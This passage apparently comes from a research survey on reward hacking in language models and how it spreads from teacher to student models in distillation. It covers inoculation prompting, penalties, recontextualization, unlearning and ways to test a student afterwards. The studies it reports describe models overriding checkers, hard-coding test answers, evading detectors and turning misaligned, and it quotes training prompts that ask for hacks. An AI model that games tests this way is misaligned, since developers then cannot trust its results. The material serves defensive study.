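T-REX uses flawed demonstrations to learn what makes one attempt better than another. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Someone ranks the demonstrations, and a network learns a reward $R$ that reproduces the ranking. For a pair in which $x_j$ ranks above $x_i$, training raises

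$$P(x_j \succ x_i) = \frac{e^{R(x_j)}}{e^{R(x_i)} + e^{R(x_j)}}.$$

RL then trains a new agent on $R$. Because $R$ can score new behavior higher than any of the demonstrations, the new agent can outperform its demonstrators. This can work even if every demonstration is flawed, as long as the ranking reflects how well each one did the intended task.

D-REX removes the need for a person to do the ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first trained an agent to imitate the demonstrations, then made it act randomly some of the time. They ranked attempts with less randomness above attempts with more and trained a reward function on these rankings, as in T-REX. This assumes that the original demonstrator does better than chance and that performance gets steadily worse as more actions are random.

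Beigi and colleagues' formula is the same as T-REX's when there is one response from each model and the later model's response is ranked first. Unlike T-REX, which uses the learned reward as it is, IR³ assumes that part of the reward is wrong and tries to remove that part.

### When a hack scores as well as honest work

These methods come mostly from robotics and games, where a flawed demonstrator is usually clumsy and earns a lower score. A reward hack, however, can score as well as honest work. If the weights depend only on the proxy reward, every passing trace gets the same weight, hack or not, so the contamination rate is the same as after outcome filtering.

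Rankings can do worse than that, because a hack sometimes scores higher than honest work. In the boat race, the circling agent outscored human players. If T-REX ranked the attempts by points, it would put circling first and could learn a reward that favours even tighter circling. A person who watched the races and knew their purpose would put it last. D-REX would also go wrong if its demonstrator circled, because adding noise tests how well an agent carries out a behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted it. Random steering would make the boat miss its targets, so the method would rank the most precise circling highest.

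Weights based on the teacher's own probabilities are no safer. Qwen3-4B's probabilities favored repetitive answers, and Cui and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two larger Qwen teachers.

Useful weights therefore have to come from information that the proxy reward lacks, such as a strict evaluator, a set of hand-checked traces, or labelled examples of hacks. With a hand-checked set, the discriminator can give a low weight to a hack that passed every test, but only if its trace contains some sign of the hack.

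## Changing the teacher, the prompts or the training

A developer whose filter misses some hacks can still change what the student learns from them. Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways to do this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of their two worst hackers. One remedy was to delete the hacked traces before SFT. The others started from the student that had already learned from the contaminated data, and changed its RL:

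- A *warning* in the prompt told the student not to edit the checker. A stricter version, partly in capitals, also prohibited tricks and said that any attempt would invalidate the solution.
- A *penalty* of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 reduced the reward for each hack.
- An *inoculation prompt* told the student during RL that it could override the checker. The researchers removed this prompt before testing.

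| Remedy | True reward during RL | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting hacked traces | Reached about 0.78 | An exact check of each trace, once, before training |
| Penalty | Recovered and kept improving | A tampering detector that runs on every RL attempt |
| Mild warning | Settled near 0.40 | A description of the loophole |
| Strict warning | Fell to zero | A description of the loophole |
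| Inoculation prompt | Fell early, then partly recovered | A description of the loophole |

Every remedy kept the hacking rate below 20%, but the remedies differed in true reward. Under the strict warning, the true reward was zero because the student had stopped solving puzzles. It had also mostly stopped hacking, so more than four-fifths of its attempts failed the test.

Khalifa and colleagues recommend deleting the hacks where a one-time exact check is possible, and using penalties otherwise. The penalties also reduced hacking on other tasks. With larger penalties, the share of hacks among passing solutions fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, still five times the original model's 3%, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

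### What a penalty leaves in place

With a penalty of $p$, an honest success earns 1, a hack earns $1-p$ and a failure earns 0. If the student's honest attempts at a puzzle succeed with probability $a$, hacking pays better on average whenever

$$1 - p > a.$$

With a penalty of 0.25, hacking is therefore the better choice on any puzzle the student solves less than 75% of the time. A penalty of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%, which fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking more.

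GRPO can also cancel a partial penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which removes any factor they all share. With a penalty of $p$, a group of only hacks and failures has rewards of $1-p$ and 0, so the hacks get exactly the same reinforcement as they would without the penalty. A partial penalty works only when at least one attempt in the group succeeds honestly.

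A penalty of 1 gives hacks and failures the same reward. If the detector is perfect, as the file comparison in Countdown-Code is, the penalized reward equals the true reward. A partial penalty makes more sense when the detector sometimes flags honest work, because a wrongly flagged solution still earns something. Training with any penalty can also teach the student to evade the detector, as a model learned to do in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

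### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting rests on an odd idea: to stop a student from learning a bad habit, ask for the habit during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied it to SFT in three steps:

1. Take the demonstrations as they are, hacks included.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the hack, such as a request for code that works only on the test shown.
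3. Train on the altered prompts, then use ordinary prompts after deployment.

Researchers trained the pretrained model Qwen-2-7B on short programming problems in which every solution hard-coded the answer to a visible test. Averaged over five runs, students trained with an inoculation prompt hacked less and solved more problems than students trained without one. Students trained with two of the four inoculation prompts also did better than the original model, although every demonstration was a hack. The researchers suggest that the students still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as one against using the language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from changing the prompt between training and testing.

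A simple calculation shows why the request should help. Suppose the student chooses between hacking and honest work, and hacks with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts. A hacked demonstration pushes $z$ upward with a force of

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial z} = 1 - \pi.$$

The force is 0.99 if the student would hack 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt, but only 0.10 if the request raises that probability to 90%. The student then has little left to learn from the hack, and what it does learn is partly tied to the request.

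Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, offer the same explanation and illustrate it with a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, using a system prompt which stated that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt after training, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. They also found early evidence that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

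The training prompt has to ask for the specific trait the developer wants to prevent. Tan and colleagues trained models on the *School of Reward Hacks* data under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This greatly reduced the wider misalignment, but the models still gamed their tasks without the prompt. To prevent the hacking as well, a developer has to know about it in advance and ask for it in the training prompt.

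A prompt's wording also affects how well it works. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They suggest trying candidate prompts on the untrained student and choosing the one that brings out the most misbehaviour. In four settings, the correlation between how much misbehaviour a prompt brought out and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

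The rule did not hold for Qwen-2-7B, where no prompt produced any hacks before training but inoculation still helped. The explanation above doesn't easily account for this. The prompts may have made hacks more likely but still too rare to appear in a sample, or the student may have learned to follow the request early in training.

Inoculation did not significantly hurt performance on the main task when the demonstrations were already clean, so a developer can add the request to a whole dataset without knowing which traces are hacks. But preliminary tests suggested that inoculation protects less as training gets longer.

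### Inoculation during RL

Asking for hacks during SFT does not create more of them, because they are already in the data. In RL the student writes its own attempts, so asking for hacks makes it hack sooner. During inoculated RL in Countdown-Code, the student hacked in nearly all its attempts. This may explain the early fall in true reward, since a student that always overrides the checker gets no practice at arithmetic. After the prompt was removed, hacking almost disappeared in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

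Inoculation worked less well on other coding tasks. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation still hacked in 23.3% to 45.1% of attempts, depending on the test prompt. Without any remedy, the rate under the training prompt was 49.8%. Countdown-Code's inoculation prompt described one specific trick, which may be why it worked much better.

The evidence is more encouraging for the wider misalignment that can follow hacking. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90% in production RL at Anthropic. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

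Azarbal and colleagues introduced *recontextualization* in 2025. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on those answers paired with a prompt that permits it. The table compares this with the other methods, including the perfect-labels experiment, where a similar swap of prompts increased hacking.

| Method | Prompt while writing answers | Prompt in training | Prompt at test time |
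|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation in SFT | Any, since the answers already exist | Asks for the hack | Ordinary |
| Inoculation in RL | Permits or asks for the hack | The same | Ordinary |
| Recontextualization | Discourages the hack | Permits the hack | Ordinary |
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages the hack | Ordinary | Ordinary |

The direction of the swap matters because training moves the model's behaviour under the training prompt towards its behaviour under the prompt that produced the answers. Suppose a model hacks in 2% of attempts when the prompt discourages hacking, 10% under an ordinary prompt and 40% when the prompt permits it. Training on answers from the discouraging prompt, but under the permissive one, pushes the 40% down towards 2%, and some of that reduction should carry over to ordinary prompts. In the perfect-labels experiment, the traces focused on passing tests more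 than they would have under an ordinary prompt, so training pushed the model towards more hacking.

The same prompt swap could work in distillation. A developer would tell the teacher not to hack, then train the student on the teacher's answers paired with a prompt that allows hacking. Any hacks the teacher still wrote would then be less surprising to the student.

### Prompts that bring the hack back

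Inoculation mostly suppresses a habit until a particular prompt brings it back. Africa and Holmes measured this by training Qwen3.6-27B on demonstrations that hard-coded test answers. Without inoculation, the student hard-coded answers in 96.3% of its solutions to new problems. Inoculation combined with clean examples cut this to 4.9%, though the clean examples may account for part of the drop. When a user typed the inoculation prompt, however, the rate rose to 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model under the same prompt. A user who tells a coding agent to do whatever makes the tests pass might accidentally come close to that prompt.

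A prompt can bring a habit back even when it means the opposite of the prompt used in training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but did so in nearly all their answers with it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

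Students that learn from another model's text may be especially prone to this. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. Under the same prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also stopped prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt from having any effect. A parallel test on Qwen3-32B found no such improvement.

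Two newer methods replace the typed request with something the developer can remove. Africa and Holmes train a new token to stand for the bad habit, use it as the inoculation prompt, and delete it before deployment. On the hard-coding task, the trained model hacked 4.4% of the time under ordinary prompts and 29.7% under the typed request, about the same as the original model. The method worked less well on Gemma, where the typed request still produced hacks 73.7% of the time, though the original model's rate was 96.9%. The habit remains in the weights, and in a separate test on dangerous sports advice, an attacker with access to them could recover much of it in two of three models.

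Riché and colleagues instead train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to show the bad trait. They attach it while the student learns its task, then discard it. Unlike a prompt, an adapter can work for traits that the student would refuse to show, or couldn't show, when asked. Across nine experiments, the adapters generally suppressed unwanted traits well and left fewer accidental triggers than prompts did, but the version that suppressed unwanted traits most also lost more of the wanted ones. None of the experiments involved reward hacks.

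### Documents that present hacking as acceptable

An inoculation prompt protects only the training run in which it appears. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether a developer could give a model the same message beforehand, so that the message would protect later training runs without a special prompt. This would help a company that releases a model for others to train.

The researchers generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with ordinary text, then trained it with RL on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and known loopholes.

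The documents led the model to speak well of reward hacking, defend it in debates and approve of its own hacks. But it learned to hack faster than the original model and ended up more misaligned after RL. The researchers suspect that the documents had strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment. Runs that began with the documents averaged between 0.37 and 0.55 across ten measures of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking runs without them. Inoculation prompting during RL kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack, even though the inoculated models hacked too.

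A second set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. Models trained on it judged actions this way more often after they learned to hack. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might work better. Still, a developer who relied on interviews with this model would have wrongly predicted how it would respond to RL.

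### Choosing or combining teachers

Using a teacher and student with different base models blocks most subliminal learning through number sequences, but it does not block hacks that appear in the text. OpenAI's o4-mini passed its trick to students from the Qwen family, and attitudes to risk have passed between model families through correct answers to science questions. Using a different base model is therefore a useful addition to filtering, but cannot replace it.

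A more targeted option is to use a second teacher for selected prompts. In the blackmail experiments, replacing a teacher's answers on roleplay prompts worked, although deleting them had failed. For hacking, the equivalent prompts would be tasks with weak or faulty tests. A teacher that rarely hacks could answer these, showing the student what to do when cheating is easy, such as solving the task anyway or reporting that a test is wrong. The main teacher could answer everything else. Choosing the prompts is difficult, since it was not obvious beforehand that roleplay was related to blackmail. No one has yet tested this approach on reward hacks.

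A model can also correct its own traces. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a coding agent that sometimes found a published fix for a bug and copied it instead of working out a repair. The developers collected such cases and had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite the turn where it went wrong and continue honestly. The paper reports that adding these examples to an earlier stage of training improved the model's alignment. The developers also took other measures, such as screening the RL tasks for loopholes, so it is unclear how much the rewritten traces would achieve alone.

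### Removing the trait before distillation

A developer who controls the teacher can try to remove its bad habit before other models imitate it. Askin and colleagues' work suggests this is feasible for some traits, since brief training on aligned answers made misaligned models behave well again. But a model that behaves well may still have the old tendency in its weights, and later training can bring the bad behavior back.

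Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation can prevent a student from inheriting such hidden abilities. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. Brief training on Korean text restored the ability. But when they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random starting weights, the student kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They found the same pattern with a model meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

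How quickly the student relearned Korean depended on its starting weights. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of a model that knew only English. It matched them almost perfectly but still relearned Korean quickly. A student that started from random weights and matched the same outputs did not. The outputs contained too little information to rebuild the ability, but the bilingual model's weights already had it.

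Training from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. If $\theta$ stands for the suppressed model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to erase and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ made the ability harder to recover but required more training to repair the rest. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, it also made dangerous knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues attribute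 this to a repair stage that used very little data.

These results fit the theory of subliminal learning, in which shared starting weights let a student recover traits that the data do not show. They also suggest that suppressing hacking in the teacher, and then distilling it into a student that does not start from the teacher's weights, could help keep the student from relearning to hack in later RL. But a language is a large body of knowledge that a model cannot easily rediscover. Hacking may be easier to relearn, because a student that can program well already knows how to write a line that makes a test return "True". RL might bring that trick back even if distillation had removed every trace of the teacher's habit.

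The suppression also has to work well in the teacher. One method left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to forget, compared with 1.3% for another, and the first method's student was less resistant to relearning. Similarly, a teacher that still hacks occasionally would put hacks in its student's data.

### Testing the finished student

None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without testing the student afterwards. The test below uses tasks that offer a loophole, and compares the student with the same model before distillation and with a second student whose teacher does not hack.

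Testing whether a student has a habit of hacking requires tasks with a loophole. Some tasks should have tests that no honest solution can pass, as in *Shallow Beliefs*, so that every pass is a hack. Others should be solvable, as in Countdown-Code, to show whether a student avoids hacking only because it has stopped doing the work. Asking each model directly to use the loophole shows whether it knows how.

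Some test prompts should resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and code with hidden security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. A developer who has used inoculation should test the model with the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite.

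The number of attempts limits which hacking rates the test can rule out. If a model never hacks in $n$ independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. Three hundred attempts without a hack are just enough to rule out a rate of 1%, which is close to the contamination rate that led to widespread hacking in Countdown-Code. Ruling out 0.06%, the rate left by the imperfect filter described earlier, would take about 5,000 attempts.

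Two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models learned to hack through RL without any demonstrations. A developer who doesn't test the student model before distillation could therefore blame the teacher for a habit that the student already had or would have learned anyway.

**A student of a matched clean teacher.** Distillation changes a student in ways unrelated to hacking, such as making it act sooner. The clean teacher's student should start from the same model as the hacking teacher's student and train on the same prompts, with traces similar in number, length and format, as in the format-matched controls for file deletion. If the original model hacks in 1% of attempts, the clean teacher's student in 4% and the hacking teacher's student in 9%, the best estimate of what the hacking teacher passed on is the 5-point difference between the students, rather than the 8-point rise over the original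 model.

The file-deletion students ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three runs of one recipe, so testing a recipe requires several training runs rather than one. Each run should use newly sampled traces as well as a new random seed, because the traces also add variation.

The units to compare are the runs, not the individual answers. An exact permutation test counts how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups give a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs in each group, there are 20 possible divisions. Even if every student of the hacking teacher hacks more than every student of the clean one, two of the 20 give a difference that large, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.1. With five runs in each group, there are 252 divisions, so the p-value can be as low as 0.008.

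**A repeat after RL.** The Countdown-Code students hardly hacked after SFT, and two of them hacked in more than 96% of attempts after RL. A test that stops before RL would have passed both. All three models in the comparison should go through the same RL, with a loophole left open on purpose, and then repeat the test. This invented example shows what the extra stage can reveal:

| Model | Hacking rate before RL | Hacking rate after RL |
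|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.2% | 3% |
| Student of the clean teacher | 0.4% | 5% |
| Student of the hacking teacher | 1.0% | 70% |

A further run with the loophole closed, like the one in *Shallow Beliefs*, separates the effects of learning to hack from the effects of RL in general. The test should last at least as many steps as the developer plans for the real student's RL, with as many attempts per step. A student that starts with half the hacking rate may take twice as long before hacking takes over, so a shorter test could end just before that happens.
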